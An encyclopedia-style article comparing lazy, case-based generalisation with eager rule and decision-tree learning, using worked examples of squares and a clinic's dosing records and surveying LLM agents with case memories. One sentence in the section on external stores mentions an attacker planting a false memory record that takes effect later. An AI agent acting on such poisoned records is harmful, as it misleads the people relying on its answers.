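# Lazy and eager generalisation: reasoning from stored cases or from rules learned in advance

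## Generalising before or after the question arrives

In machine learning, a system generalises when it uses past examples to answer a question that none of them answers exactly. An eager system generalises during training, condensing its examples into a rule or formula that it uses to answer all later questions. A lazy system stores the examples and generalises from them only when a question arrives. Decision trees and most neural networks are eager. Nearest-neighbour methods are lazy, and so is case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving the solution to an old one and adapting it. The terms "lazy" and "eager" were established by the late 1990s. It is still an open question which kind of system copes more safely with a situation unlike anything in its past.

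In the standard illustration, a rule-induction program, which derives general if-then rules from examples, receives three recipes, for plain, Dutch apple and banana pancakes. It has to produce rules for every kind of pancake before anybody has ordered any. The recipes support many generalisations, and the rules could generalise over types of fruit, for instance, or over how wet the filling is. The program cannot tell from the recipes which generalisations will matter when someone later asks for, say, blueberry pancakes.

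A case-based reasoner with the same recipes starts from the order. It can fetch the plain recipe, keep the batter and frying method, and add blueberries. It still generalises, by assuming that the plain batter also works with blueberries, but it makes only the generalisation needed for that order.

Adapting a stored case can still go wrong. In the usual example, the cook stirs blueberries into pancake batter and the batter turns blue, so the repaired recipe adds them after the batter is in the pan. Choosing plain pancakes, rather than blueberry muffins, as the relevant recipe also requires a measure of similarity. Designers normally choose that measure before any order comes in, so they still have to guess in advance, but about similarity instead of rules.

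Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, make a modern version of the pancake argument. A language model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually say whom Plato taught. It generally fails when asked who taught Aristotle, though it answers easily when the original sentence is in the prompt. Trainers can add reversed sentences to the training data, but they must work out beforehand which reversals, or which other uses of a fact, somebody will need. Retrieving the original sentence at question time avoids this problem. The experiments used an "oracle" that always supplied a relevant document, so they did not test how hard it is to find one. Lampinen and colleagues also stress that ordinary training generalises well in many cases, sometimes to quite unfamiliar inputs.

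### The two procedures

Call the stored examples $D$ and the learning algorithm $A$. Training is the stage at which the algorithm processes $D$. A query, $x$, is a new input that needs an answer. An eager learner computes

$$h = A(D)$$

and then answers each query with $h(x)$. A lazy learner computes

$$A(D, x)$$

from scratch each time. The eager algorithm returns a function $h$ that exists before any query does. The lazy algorithm takes the query as a second input and never writes down a general function at all.

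Most eager systems are parametric models, meaning that $h$ is a formula with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, called weights in a neural network. Training sets these numbers, and the model then answers without consulting the training examples. *The General Theory of Localization Methods* (2026) describes this as first estimating the parameters $\hat\theta$ from the sample, then predicting from the distribution $P(x|\hat\theta)$. It also notes that a lazy model may involve no learning process at all, despite the name "lazy learning".

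For a fixed $D$, a lazy algorithm's answers to all possible queries define a function. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Instance-Based Learning* shows this function for the simplest nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the single closest example. The function is a patchwork of polygons, one around each stored example. An eager learner able to represent that patchwork could produce it before any query arrives. The timing therefore affects the answers only if the eager learner is restricted in which functions it can use. For this reason, Mitchell's comparison gives both learners the same set of functions to choose from.

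Generalising before or after the question arrives can change the answer, even when both learners may use only straight lines. Suppose the examples are the squares of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The eager learner must fit one line to all five points, and the least-squares fit is the flat line $y = 2$. The lazy learner can draw a new line for each query through the two nearest stored points. For the square of 0.5, which is 0.25, the eager answer is 2 and the lazy answer is 0.5. For the square of 4, which is 16 and far outside the examples, the eager answer is still 2 and the lazy answer is 10. The lazy answer is closer in both cases.

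If the eager learner can use quadratics, it recovers $y = x^2$ and correctly predicts 16 at $x = 4$. A richer set of functions still does not guarantee the right answer, because $x^2 + 0.01x(x^2-1)(x^2-4)$ passes through the same five points and gives 23.2 at $x = 4$. The examples alone cannot determine which curve is right beyond their range, so the learner needs a prior assumption, made through the choice of either formula or neighbours.

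### When a system generalises, and what it keeps

The word "lazy" usually covers two properties. In *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application*, Aha describes a purely lazy problem solver as one that defers processing until a request comes, answers by combining stored data, and discards its intermediate results. Deferring concerns timing, whereas answering from stored data requires that the cases still exist. Aha preferred "lazy" to names such as "memory-based" because it covers both. The label is convenient, but it hides the fact that a solver can have one property without the other.

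Radial basis function networks separate them. A network of this type computes

$$h(x) = w_0 + \sum_{u=1}^{k} w_u \, e^{-d(x_u,\,x)^2 / 2\sigma_u^2}$$

where each unit $u$ has a centre $x_u$, a width $\sigma_u$ and a weight $w_u$, and $d$ is distance. A unit contributes almost nothing unless the input lies near its centre. Training first fixes the centres and widths, then fits the weights so that the whole sum matches the data. One option is to put a unit on every training example, in which case the network can reproduce all the training answers exactly. The result looks a good deal like a case base, a collection of cases held for retrieval, since each unit sits on a remembered input and affects only its own neighbourhood. Yet the network is eager. Its weights are final before any query arrives, and as *Instance-Based Learning* points out, its local pieces surround the training examples and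 not the query.

A lazy learner generalises only when a query arrives, so it must keep $D$, or some stand-in for it, until then. A learner that keeps the cases can still generalise before any query arrives.

Methods also differ in how much work they leave until the query arrives. Online shops that recommend items by similarity often compute each item's neighbours overnight and look them up during the day. Aha describes the opposite hybrid, a decision-tree method that builds only the path a given query needs. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) uses the word "lazy" more strictly than most. It calls averaging the $k$ nearest neighbours, the stored cases closest to the query, "hardly a lazy approach" when $k$ is fixed beforehand, because so little is left to decide once the query appears.

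By that standard, few working systems are purely lazy. The largest eager component in current systems is usually the embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that a trained network assigns to an input so that similar inputs lie close together. A language model that looks up related text commonly finds it by comparing embeddings after the question arrives, but training has already determined which inputs count as similar.

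In neural network theory, "lazy training" means training in which the weights barely move from their starting values, as *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes. This sense of "lazy" is different from the one used here.

### Costs and noise

Training a basic nearest-neighbour system consists of storing examples, so most of the computation happens when a query arrives. Cunningham and Delany (2020) explain in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* that with $n$ cases described by $d$ features, each query takes time proportional to $n \times d$. Indexes and approximate search greatly reduce this time. A parametric model takes more computation to train, but the time it needs per answer is then fixed, however many examples it was trained on, and it no longer needs to store them.

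Storing the cases preserves all their information. Aha argues that raw cases can serve several purposes, while a rule is generally useful only for the purpose that guided its construction. For example, the stored recipes will help someone who wants to know which recipes use the most eggs, but the rule inducer's pancake rules will not.

Keeping everything has a drawback at query time, because a plain distance measure counts every attribute, relevant or not. *Instance-Based Learning* gives the example of cases with 20 attributes of which only 2 matter. Two cases that agree on both relevant attributes can still lie far apart, and the other 18 then determine which cases count as neighbours. Rule and tree learners select a subset of attributes as they train. A lazy system can get a similar effect by weighting the attributes, but learning those weights is normally an eager step.

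People often say that eager methods handle noise better, and the squares example shows in what sense. An eager fit spreads the error from a bad record thinly across its answers, while a lazy learner concentrates it near that record and wherever it extrapolates from it. Suppose someone recorded the square of 1 as 10. The single fitted line becomes $y = 3.8 + 0.9x$, so every eager answer changes except where the old and new lines cross. The lazy learner gives 5 for the square of 0.5, which is worse than the eager answer of 4.25, and −8 for the square of 4, but its answer for the square of −0.5 doesn't change.

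Averaging over more neighbours reduces the effect of noisy cases, given enough data. Another remedy is to delete any case that disagrees with its neighbours. Cunningham and Delany caution that this can also remove genuine exceptions, which may look exactly like noise. This is a problem if a safety engineer most wants to keep the rare, surprising cases.

### What "safer" means

Accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence of safety in novel situations. More direct measures are how large a system's errors are on unfamiliar inputs, whether it signals that an input is unfamiliar, and how well people can trace and correct its mistakes. Whether the system generalises before or after the question arrives mostly affects the size of its errors. Signalling and correction depend at least as much on whether it keeps its cases as on when it generalises.

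**Error on unfamiliar inputs.** Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike those the system trained on. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision-based landing, gives the usual definition as an input not drawn from the training distribution, but notes that interpretations vary. A system with a case base has two collections to compare an input against, so "unfamiliar" means little unless one specifies the collection. If a hospital adds records of a new disease to the case base its diagnostic model consults, the next patient with that disease will be unlike anything in the model's training data but very like something in the case base. If the hospital purges its records of an old condition, the next patient with that condition will resemble cases in the training data but nothing in the case base. *Out-of-Distribution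 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also considers intended use, tying safety claims to a defined operating domain outside which they do not apply.

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that makes a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, holds that a model in this position should in effect abstain by answering "I don't know". He illustrates this with a model fitted to a sine wave between −π and π. The model cannot predict correctly outside that range, but the uncertainty it outputs grows there, and a user can compare it with the uncertainty inside the range.

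The lazy learner of squares can produce a warning of this sort with little extra work, by measuring the distance from a query to the nearest stored case. Between −2 and 2, that distance is never more than 0.5, but for the query 4 it is 2. The flat line $y = 2$ provides no such warning by itself, though an eager learner that also kept the inputs could run the same check. No warning of any kind is fully reliable. Valdenegro-Toro shows a network trained on handwritten digits that reports low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing.

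Errors are easier to trace and correct in a lazy learner than in an eager one. When the lazy learner answers 5 for the square of 0.5, an engineer can look at the two cases it used, find that one gives the square of 1 as 10, and fix that record. The answer then returns to 0.5, as close to the true 0.25 as straight lines between these points allow. The eager learner's two numbers, 3.8 and 0.9, don't show which record is wrong, so the engineer has to find the mistake in the original data, if anyone kept it, and fit the line again. The radial basis function network falls in between. An engineer can see which units were active, but training fitted their weights jointly, so removing one case properly means refitting.

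For language models the gap is wider. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) asks where exactly in the weights a user's birthday would be, and notes that storing each new fact there requires fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. *Learning to Remember* (2026) likewise finds that memory in the weights is often less transparent and harder to edit safely than an external store, though it can be efficient when the model runs.

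External stores can also fail. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes summaries written months earlier that override newer evidence because they match the query more strongly, and deleted records that survive in copies derived from them. A store that is easy to correct may also be easy to tamper with. An attacker can plant a false record in one ordinary session that takes effect much later.

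## How a case-based reasoner answers a query

A case-based reasoner retrieves an old solution, adapts it, checks whether the adapted solution worked, and keeps a record for next time. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, called these four steps retrieve, reuse, revise and retain, and people still describe case-based systems in those terms. Each step can fail in its own way, and an error in one can pass unnoticed into the next.

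### Retrieve

Retrieval starts from a description of the new problem, which may be incomplete, and ends with one or more stored cases. Many systems describe every case by the same list of attributes and rank the cases by a weighted distance,

$$d(x, c) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j \,(x_j - c_j)^2}$$

where $x_j$ and $c_j$ are the values of attribute $j$ in the query and in the stored case, and the weight $w_j$ sets how much that attribute counts.

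An invented clinic has records of eight patients. Each record gives the patient's age, a kidney score from 0 to 100 where higher is healthier, and what the doctors did. Four patients got the standard dose of a drug, and four got a referral to a specialist. The query is a five-year-old with a kidney score of 88. The right answer is a referral, because the standard dose is for adults.

| Age | Kidney score | Treatment | Distance from the child |
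|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | Standard dose | 25.1 |
| 40 | 85 | Standard dose | 35.1 |
| 50 | 80 | Standard dose | 45.7 |
| 60 | 75 | Standard dose | 56.5 |
| 55 | 40 | Referred | 69.3 |
| 45 | 30 | Referred | 70.5 |
| 65 | 35 | Referred | 80.1 |
| 70 | 30 | Referred | 87.1 |

With both weights set to 1, the nearest case is the 30-year-old, so the system retrieves a patient who got the standard dose. The distance is 25.1, which is large enough to be a warning if anyone checks it.

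The problem is that the records contain no children, and changing the weights would not fix it. The 30-year-old is the closest patient to the child in both age and kidney score, so that case stays nearest however much each attribute counts. Testing the system on its own records would not reveal the problem. If an engineer hides each patient in turn and has the system answer from the nearest remaining case, it gets all eight right.

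Richer case records offer some protection. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes "validated retrieval", in which each stored case carries a set of tests and their results. The system uses a case only if the query gives the same results on every test. This protects only against differences that somebody has thought to test for. If the clinic's records included the test "is the patient over 18?", the child would match none of them and the system would have no case to work from.

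The most similar case is not always the most useful, even when the records are good. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues explain that it is sometimes impossible to adapt because the system lacks the knowledge to do so. To avoid this problem, Déjà Vu, a program that designed control software for industrial plants, estimated during retrieval how hard each candidate would be to adapt, which made failed adaptations much less common.

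### Reuse

The reuse step produces a proposed solution from the query and the retrieved case. The simplest method is to copy the old solution. Copying suits classification, where many cases share a few possible answers, but it ignores every difference between the two problems. In a clinic, for example, copying an adult's treatment would give a child the standard adult dose.

Transformation edits the old solution, using rules for particular differences. CHEF, a menu-planning program from the 1980s, could turn a recipe for beef and broccoli into one for chicken and snow peas by swapping the ingredients and then adding a step for skinning the chicken. The clinic's system could likewise scale the dose to body weight, but it would need a rule for doing so and the child's weight, which its records leave out. Transformation ignores any difference it has no rule for, just as copying does.

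Replay, which Aamodt and Plaza call derivational reuse, repeats the reasoning behind the old solution. The stored case has to include the options considered, the dead ends and the justification for each choice. The system works through the same steps with the new facts, trying first what succeeded before. Suppose the 30-year-old's record contains two steps: the kidneys are healthy, so the drug will clear normally; the patient is an adult, so the adult dose applies. Replay fails for the child at the second step because its justification no longer holds.

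Replay is therefore the most likely of these methods to expose a bad match, if someone recorded the justification. The system also needs another way to solve the problem when the old reasoning fails. Prodigy/Analogy, a planning program that replays old plans, then goes back to ordinary planning.

### Revise

In the revision step, the proposed solution is tested and then confirmed or repaired. Someone usually tests it outside the system, by trying it in the real world or asking an expert. Aamodt and Plaza note that a medical treatment may take from a few hours to several months to show whether it worked. The system can store the case in the meantime but must mark it as unevaluated. For the five-year-old, a real-world test would mean giving the drug, so someone has to check the dose beforehand.

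CHEF tested its recipes on an internal model of cooking. When a recipe failed, the program used causal knowledge to explain the failure and added steps to prevent it. It also stored the kind of situation that had caused the failure, so that it could predict the same problem when planning later recipes. This works only if the internal model is right about the new situation. For example, a medical simulator built only for adults would wrongly approve an adult dose for a child.

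### Retain

Retention updates the case base with the result of the episode. The system may add a new case, merge it with an old one, or adjust its retrieval weights. Failures are worth keeping as well as successes, because the system can then find a similar failure before repeating it. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues observe that most systems record only the problem and the final solution, and assume that the solution worked. If nobody checked, the system may reuse a faulty solution on later problems.

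A single correction can change the system's answer immediately. Suppose the clinic had earlier seen a seven-year-old with a kidney score of 85, and the system had retained the case as (7, 85), referred, after a doctor overruled its answer. That child, at a distance of 3.6, is now the five-year-old's nearest neighbour, so the system gives the right answer.

An unweighted vote of the three nearest neighbours still gives the wrong one, because the 30-year-old and the 40-year-old outvote the child. The usual remedy is to weight each vote by the inverse square of its distance:

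$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_v \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d(x, c_i)^2}\,[\,y_i = v\,]$$

Here $y_i$ is the treatment in the $i$-th nearest case, and the bracket equals 1 if that treatment is $v$ and 0 otherwise. Referral now scores $1/13 = 0.077$, and the standard dose scores $1/629 + 1/1234 = 0.0024$. The one nearby record outweighs all eight adults combined, and it would carry the same weight if a clerk had entered the wrong treatment.

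How far the correction reaches depends on which other cases are on file. With these records, the nearest-neighbour rule refers patients with a score of 88 up to the age of about 18. It is a coincidence that this cutoff sounds sensible. If the youngest patient on the standard dose had been 50, the cutoff would be about 29, and the system would refer healthy 25-year-olds.

### What designers settle in advance

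Bergmann and Schaaf, in *Structural Case-Based Reasoning and Ontology-Based Knowledge Management*, list four places where a case-based reasoner holds knowledge: the vocabulary for describing cases, the similarity measure, the rules for transforming solutions, and the cases themselves. Designers prepare the first three before problem-solving begins. These preparations are generalisations too. By recording only age and kidney score, the clinic's designers have assumed that those two numbers are enough to choose a treatment for any future patient.

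The units used in a similarity measure can change a medical decision without anyone intending it. For a 50-year-old with a kidney score of 58, when age is measured in years, the nearest case is the 55-year-old with a score of 40, at a distance of 18.7, and the answer is to refer. If the clinic records ages in months, every age gap becomes 12 times as large, which is the same as giving age a weight of 144. The nearest case is then the 50-year-old with a score of 80, at a distance of 22, and the answer is the standard dose.

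Engineers can learn the weights instead of guessing them. *Instance-Based Learning* describes one method, which is to hold some cases back, test how well different weights classify them, and keep the best weights. When the engineer holds back the clinic's eight records one at a time, the system classifies all eight patients correctly using years, but only three using months. The 
weights are learned from the adults on file, but the system will also apply them to children.

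Adaptation rules take a lot of expert work to write, so researchers have also looked for ways to learn them automatically. DIAL, a planner for disaster response, stored the changes people made by hand to its plans and reused them on later plans. Other methods compare pairs of stored cases and infer from the differences between two problems how their solutions should differ.

Even with this preparation, cases can be easier to maintain than a full set of rules. In 1986 engineers at the shipbuilder General Dynamics began writing rules for choosing and fitting valves. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the rules worked well at first but proved brittle and hard to maintain, and a case-based system went into use in 1990. Over about ten months it handled 20,000 problems at a cost about 10 per cent lower than that of the earlier manual procedures. Because the comparison is with manual procedures, the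 saving doesn't show how cases compare with rules. The developers used the old rules to organise the new case base and fill it with its first cases.

### Deciding which cases to forget

Search takes longer as the case base grows, while new cases help less because more of them resemble old ones. Eventually an extra case adds more search time than it saves in adaptation. Researchers call this the swamping problem, and faster search delays it but does not prevent it.

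The obvious remedy is to delete cases. Designers of earlier learning systems often ranked stored items by a utility score, calculated as how often the system uses an item times the average time it saves, minus the time spent checking whether it matches. Those systems could also solve problems from first principles, so a bad deletion only slowed them down. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, pointed out that a pure case-based reasoner has no such fallback. If it deletes the only case that could solve some problem, it can no longer solve that problem. The seven-year-old's record is at risk of deletion because a clinic that sees few children will rarely use it, which gives it a low utility score.

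Their alternative is to ask what the system could still solve without each case. They define two sets for every case $c$ in the case base $C$:

$$\text{Coverage}(c) = \{c' \in C : c \text{ can be adapted to solve } c'\}$$

$$\text{Reachable}(c) = \{c' \in C : c' \text{ can be adapted to solve } c\}$$

A case is pivotal if no other case can solve it. It is auxiliary if one of the cases that can solve it covers everything it covers and more. Support cases and spanning cases fall between these extremes. Support cases come in groups with identical coverage, and spanning cases link regions that other cases already cover. The system deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only when no others are left.

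Suppose the clinic allows the system to copy a treatment only between patients less than 15 apart. The seven-year-old's record is pivotal because no other record can supply a treatment for that patient, so it stays in the case base. The 30-year-old's record is auxiliary because the 40-year-old's record covers the same patients and also the 50-year-old.

Smyth and Keane tested their method on a system for valuing houses. The system began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could hold at most 75. As it learned new cases and deleted old ones, their method kept it solving 100 per cent of the test problems. Deleting by utility score lowered this to 80 per cent, worse than the 86 per cent from deleting at random. The original case base contained 20 pivotal cases and seven groups of support cases, so 27 well-chosen cases would have been enough to solve every test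 problem.

The method assumes that future problems will resemble the stored cases, which is false for a novel situation. The clinic's eight adult records cover one another well, so the calculation would not reveal that records of children are missing. The method will also keep a mistyped record that lies far from all the others, because such a record looks pivotal. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* confirms that the deletion method is sensitive to noisy cases.

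### Language models as adapters

A language model can adapt a case without hand-written transformation rules. Engineers put the retrieved case and the query into the model's prompt, and the model writes the new solution.

*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) describes a system of this kind for Kaggle competitions, in which entrants try to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. It uses Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model small enough for a modest engineering team to run itself. Each stored case contains a description of the problem, a summary of the solution, the complete program and measurements of how well it did. In each round, the model proposes an experiment and then writes the code for it, and the system gives it retrieved cases at both steps.

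Revision takes unusually little effort here because the system can run the program and score its predictions. Before retaining a case, the system runs five quality checks and looks for near-duplicates. Memento, an earlier research agent, keeps every case, and Stocker notes that its developers acknowledge the swamping problem.

Stocker compared the system with an otherwise identical one that retrieved no cases, running each four times on two competitions, with eight rounds per run. In Spaceship Titanic, a classification contest, accuracy was 0.8147 with cases and 0.8098 without, and it varied much less between runs when the system used cases. In NOMAD 2018, the system without cases improved more because it explored more widely. The retrieved cases were close in meaning to the new problems, with an average embedding similarity of 0.88, but the new programs overlapped much less with the old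 ones, at 0.31. This suggests that the model borrowed ideas without copying code, although Stocker had not yet run the controlled experiments that could confirm it. All the cases came from the same competition as the query, so the experiment did not test how the system would handle an unfamiliar problem.

Using a language model also moves the adaptation knowledge into the model's weights, where nobody can read it as they could read CHEF's rules. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of a retrieved case influence a model's decision. The researchers wrote 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, under paraphrased versions of nine public policies. They showed the model each request with three past cases that were near-copies of it, then changed either the facts of those cases or their recorded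 decisions.

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39.1 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence reduced the effect to 21.8 points. When a keyword search chose the cases from a store, reversing the stored decisions still moved DeepSeek's answers 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. A wrong outcome that isn't corrected during revision can therefore lead to wrong answers to later queries.

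Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The facts of the past cases influenced all six models in the opposite direction. When the researchers removed the decisions, approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. For example, one guest's hot water ran out after ten minutes, which looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having no hot water at all, as guests in past cases did.

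In classical case-based reasoning, a retrieved case that deserved approval counts in favour of approving a similar request. A language model may instead use it as a standard that the new request fails to meet. The model's stated reasons may not reveal how it used the case. DeepSeek denied the hot-water request all six times when three past cases were labelled as denied, and approved it all six times when the same cases were labelled as approved. A sampled reason for approving it cites the policy's rule on missing amenities.

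### Storing lessons instead of cases

Some developers now have the model draw a lesson from each case and store the lesson. In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) propose storing professional knowledge learned from past tasks rather than the answers to those tasks. Their system sorts this knowledge into background facts, warnings drawn from failures, reusable methods, and an ordering of past cases from easy to hard. After each task, it searches the log for known kinds of failure and writes new advice. For example, if a task failed because some data had the wrong format, it might add a rule to recheck the format of each field. For each new task, the system retrieves the relevant material and adds it to the prompt.

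On six kinds of complex task, this method matched or beat the best of four other ways of prompting the model. None of the four retrieved a similar past case and adapted it, so the results don't show that lessons work better than cases.

When a model writes a lesson from a case, it does part of the generalising before the query arrives. From the seven-year-old's record, it might write "refer children under ten" or "check body weight before giving the standard dose". The two lessons give different instructions for a 12-year-old, and the model has to choose between them before any 12-year-old arrives. Storing the case itself leaves that choice open until the query. Retrieving lessons on demand, as *Transferable Expertise* does, postpones only the decision about which lessons apply. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes a system in which the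 model distils one lesson from four attempts at each training problem, and the system selects among the lessons once it has a query.

Many such lessons rest on very little evidence. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a library that extracts short lessons from an agent's past runs and merges those with the same meaning. It extracted 290 lessons from 147 runs and merged them into 191 guidelines. About three-quarters of the guidelines (144) each came from only one lesson. But the library records the number of supporting lessons with each guideline, so users can see which ones have little support.

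Another safeguard is to keep the original case alongside the lesson. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), each lesson has a link to the case behind it and a note of when it does and doesn't apply. An engineer who doubts "refer children under ten" could check the seven-year-old's record and see that it doesn't mention the age of ten.

Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, do all the generalising during training. They collect records of a model's past attempts to use software tools and work out how hard each task was and what kind of mistake occurred. They use these findings to shape the rewards in further training, which teaches the model to reason briefly on easy tasks and to format its requests correctly. Accuracy rose by up to 5.85 percentage points, and the model's reasoning became 26 per cent shorter on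 average. The trained model retrieves no cases, so correcting a record would not change its answers.

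## How rules are induced in advance

Rule induction also does all its generalising during training. The result is either a decision tree or a set of if-then rules.

### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart that tests one attribute at each step and gives an answer at each leaf. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) described ID3, a program that builds the tree from the top down. Its successor, C4.5, is still widely used, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

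The program starts with all the cases, picks the test that best separates the answers, and divides the cases by their results. It then does the same with each group. A group becomes a leaf when its cases all have the same answer or when no test helps. To compare tests, the program uses entropy, a measure of how mixed the answers in a set of cases $D$ are:

$$\text{Info}(D) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

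Here $p_j$ is the proportion of cases with answer $j$. Entropy is 0 bits when all the cases agree and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. The information gain of a test $T$ is the amount by which it lowers the average entropy:

$$\text{Gain}(D,T) = \text{Info}(D) - \sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\text{Info}(D_i)$$

where the $D_i$ are the groups that the test produces. For a numeric attribute, C4.5 sorts the cases by value and tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values.

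In the clinic's eight records, four patients got the standard dose and four got a referral, so the entropy is 1 bit. These are the best kidney threshold and the three best age thresholds:

| Test | At or below the threshold | Above the threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney score, 57.5 | 4 referred | 4 standard dose | 1.00 |
| Age, 42.5 | 2 standard dose | 2 standard dose, 4 referred | 0.31 |
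| Age, 62.5 | 4 standard dose, 2 referred | 2 referred | 0.31 |
| Age, 52.5 | 3 standard dose, 1 referred | 1 standard dose, 3 referred | 0.19 |

The kidney test separates the two treatments perfectly for all eight patients, so the tree needs no other test. It refers patients who score 57.5 or less and gives everyone else the standard dose. If an engineer hides each patient in turn and relearns the tree from the other seven, the new tree is right about the hidden patient every time.

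The five-year-old with a score of 88 therefore gets the standard adult dose, the same wrong answer that the nearest neighbour gave. The nearest neighbour's distance of 25.1 was at least a warning. The tree has no equivalent because it leaves out age, so nobody could tell from it that the youngest patient on file was 30.

ID3 had a crude way to abstain. When it split on an attribute with a fixed list of values, it made a branch for every value and labelled a leaf "null" if no training case reached it. The tree then failed to classify any query that reached that leaf. Quinlan preferred to give such a leaf the most common answer among the training cases at the node above it. For a patient unlike any on file, a null leaf might be safer, since a doctor would have to decide. A null leaf would not have helped the clinic, though, because a tree that tests only the kidney score has no branches for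 age.

Suppose the clinic adds the seven-year-old with a score of 85, whom a doctor referred, and relearns the tree. The kidney test still comes first, with a gain of 0.59. The high-scoring group now contains four adults on the standard dose and one referred child. An age threshold of 18.5, halfway between 7 and 30, separates the child from the adults. The new tree classifies the five-year-old as a referral.

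This correction applies to everyone aged 18 or under, whatever their kidney score. The nearest-neighbour system would still give the standard dose to a 17-year-old with a score of 100, who is closer to the 30-year-old than to the child. But the tree learner needed the clinic's old records to find the threshold of 18.5, because the first tree contained no ages. *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (Utgoff, 1989) showed that a program can revise its existing tree as each case arrives, instead of starting again, and end with the same tree that ID3 would have built.

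Choosing one test at a time, without looking ahead, can produce a needlessly complicated tree. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) recounts an experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg generated data from known trees and tried to recover those trees from it. The learned trees were on average about twice as deep as the true ones. But accuracy hardly fell as the true trees grew, as long as the amount of data grew in proportion.

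### Learning one rule at a time

Other programs write rules directly, usually with a strategy called separate-and-conquer. The learner finds a rule that covers many cases with the desired answer and few others, sets aside the cases the rule covers, and looks for another rule to cover the rest. Each rule starts with no conditions, so it applies to every case, and the learner adds whichever condition improves it most.

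If the learner scored rules by their accuracy on the training data, a rule that covered a single case correctly would beat a rule that was right about 49 cases and wrong about one. A common remedy is the Laplace correction,

$$H = \frac{n_+ + 1}{n_+ + n_- + c}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of cases the rule gets right and wrong, and $c$ is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, the one-case rule now scores 0.67 and the broader rule 0.96.

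On the clinic's nine records, the first rule for referral is "kidney score at most 57.5", which covers four patients correctly and scores 0.83. The learner sets those four aside, leaving only the child, whom it can cover with "age at most 18.5". That rule scores 0.67 because it covers only one patient. Domingos (1996), in *Unifying Instance-Based and Rule-Based Induction*, describes this as a general weakness of the strategy, since later rules have fewer and fewer cases to support them. Rules that cover five cases or fewer are often wrong, but deleting them often increases the overall error.

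If no rule covers a query, most systems apply a default rule, which gives the most common answer. An unfamiliar query can therefore receive an answer unrelated to its features.

The two ways of learning rules can also be combined. *RIFF* (2024) describes a fraud detection method that grows decision trees, then builds a rule set from their best rules while keeping either false alarms or the total number of alerts within a limit.

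### What rules keep and what they discard

Rules can be far smaller than the data they are learned from. In one of Domingos's experiments, programs learned to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. With each condition and each answer counted as one unit, the stored cases took up about 125,000 units and the rules from C4.5 about 39. Both methods were right almost 100 per cent of the time.

In *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, Quinlan explains compression by imagining a sender who must tell a receiver the correct answer for every training case. The sender can transmit a theory followed by a list of exceptions. A more detailed theory takes longer to send but leaves fewer exceptions. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

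Compression also helps with noise, because a theory that accounts for every clerical error is longer than one that ignores them. In Quinlan's 1986 paper, the smallest tree that fits a set of 14 Saturday mornings has 8 nodes, but if one morning is mislabelled, the smallest tree has 12. Most programs therefore prune the tree, putting a single leaf in place of branches that add little accuracy, or split a group only when there is enough evidence.

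In the same paper, Quinlan measured how noise affected such a learner, using 551 chess positions described by 39 yes-or-no attributes. Replacing 5 per cent of the answers with random ones gave an error rate of 2.6 per cent, while doing the same to the values of every attribute gave 11.9 per cent. In a related test, at higher noise levels, a perfect tree learned from clean data did worse on noisy queries than an imperfect tree learned from equally noisy data.

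Trees can also cope well with the irrelevant attributes that mislead a plain distance measure. When Quinlan added 20 random attributes to each of 20 datasets, the older version of C4.5 made 12 per cent more errors on average, while errors rose much less in a new version that was stricter about using numeric tests. Units of measurement don't matter either, since a tree uses only the order of numeric values. Recording ages in months changed one of the nearest-neighbour system's answers but would not change any of the tree's.

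But protection against noise can also remove a genuine exception. The new C4.5 charges every numeric test for the information needed to specify its threshold. With $N$ distinct values among the cases in $D$, the charge is

$$\frac{\log_2(N-1)}{|D|}$$

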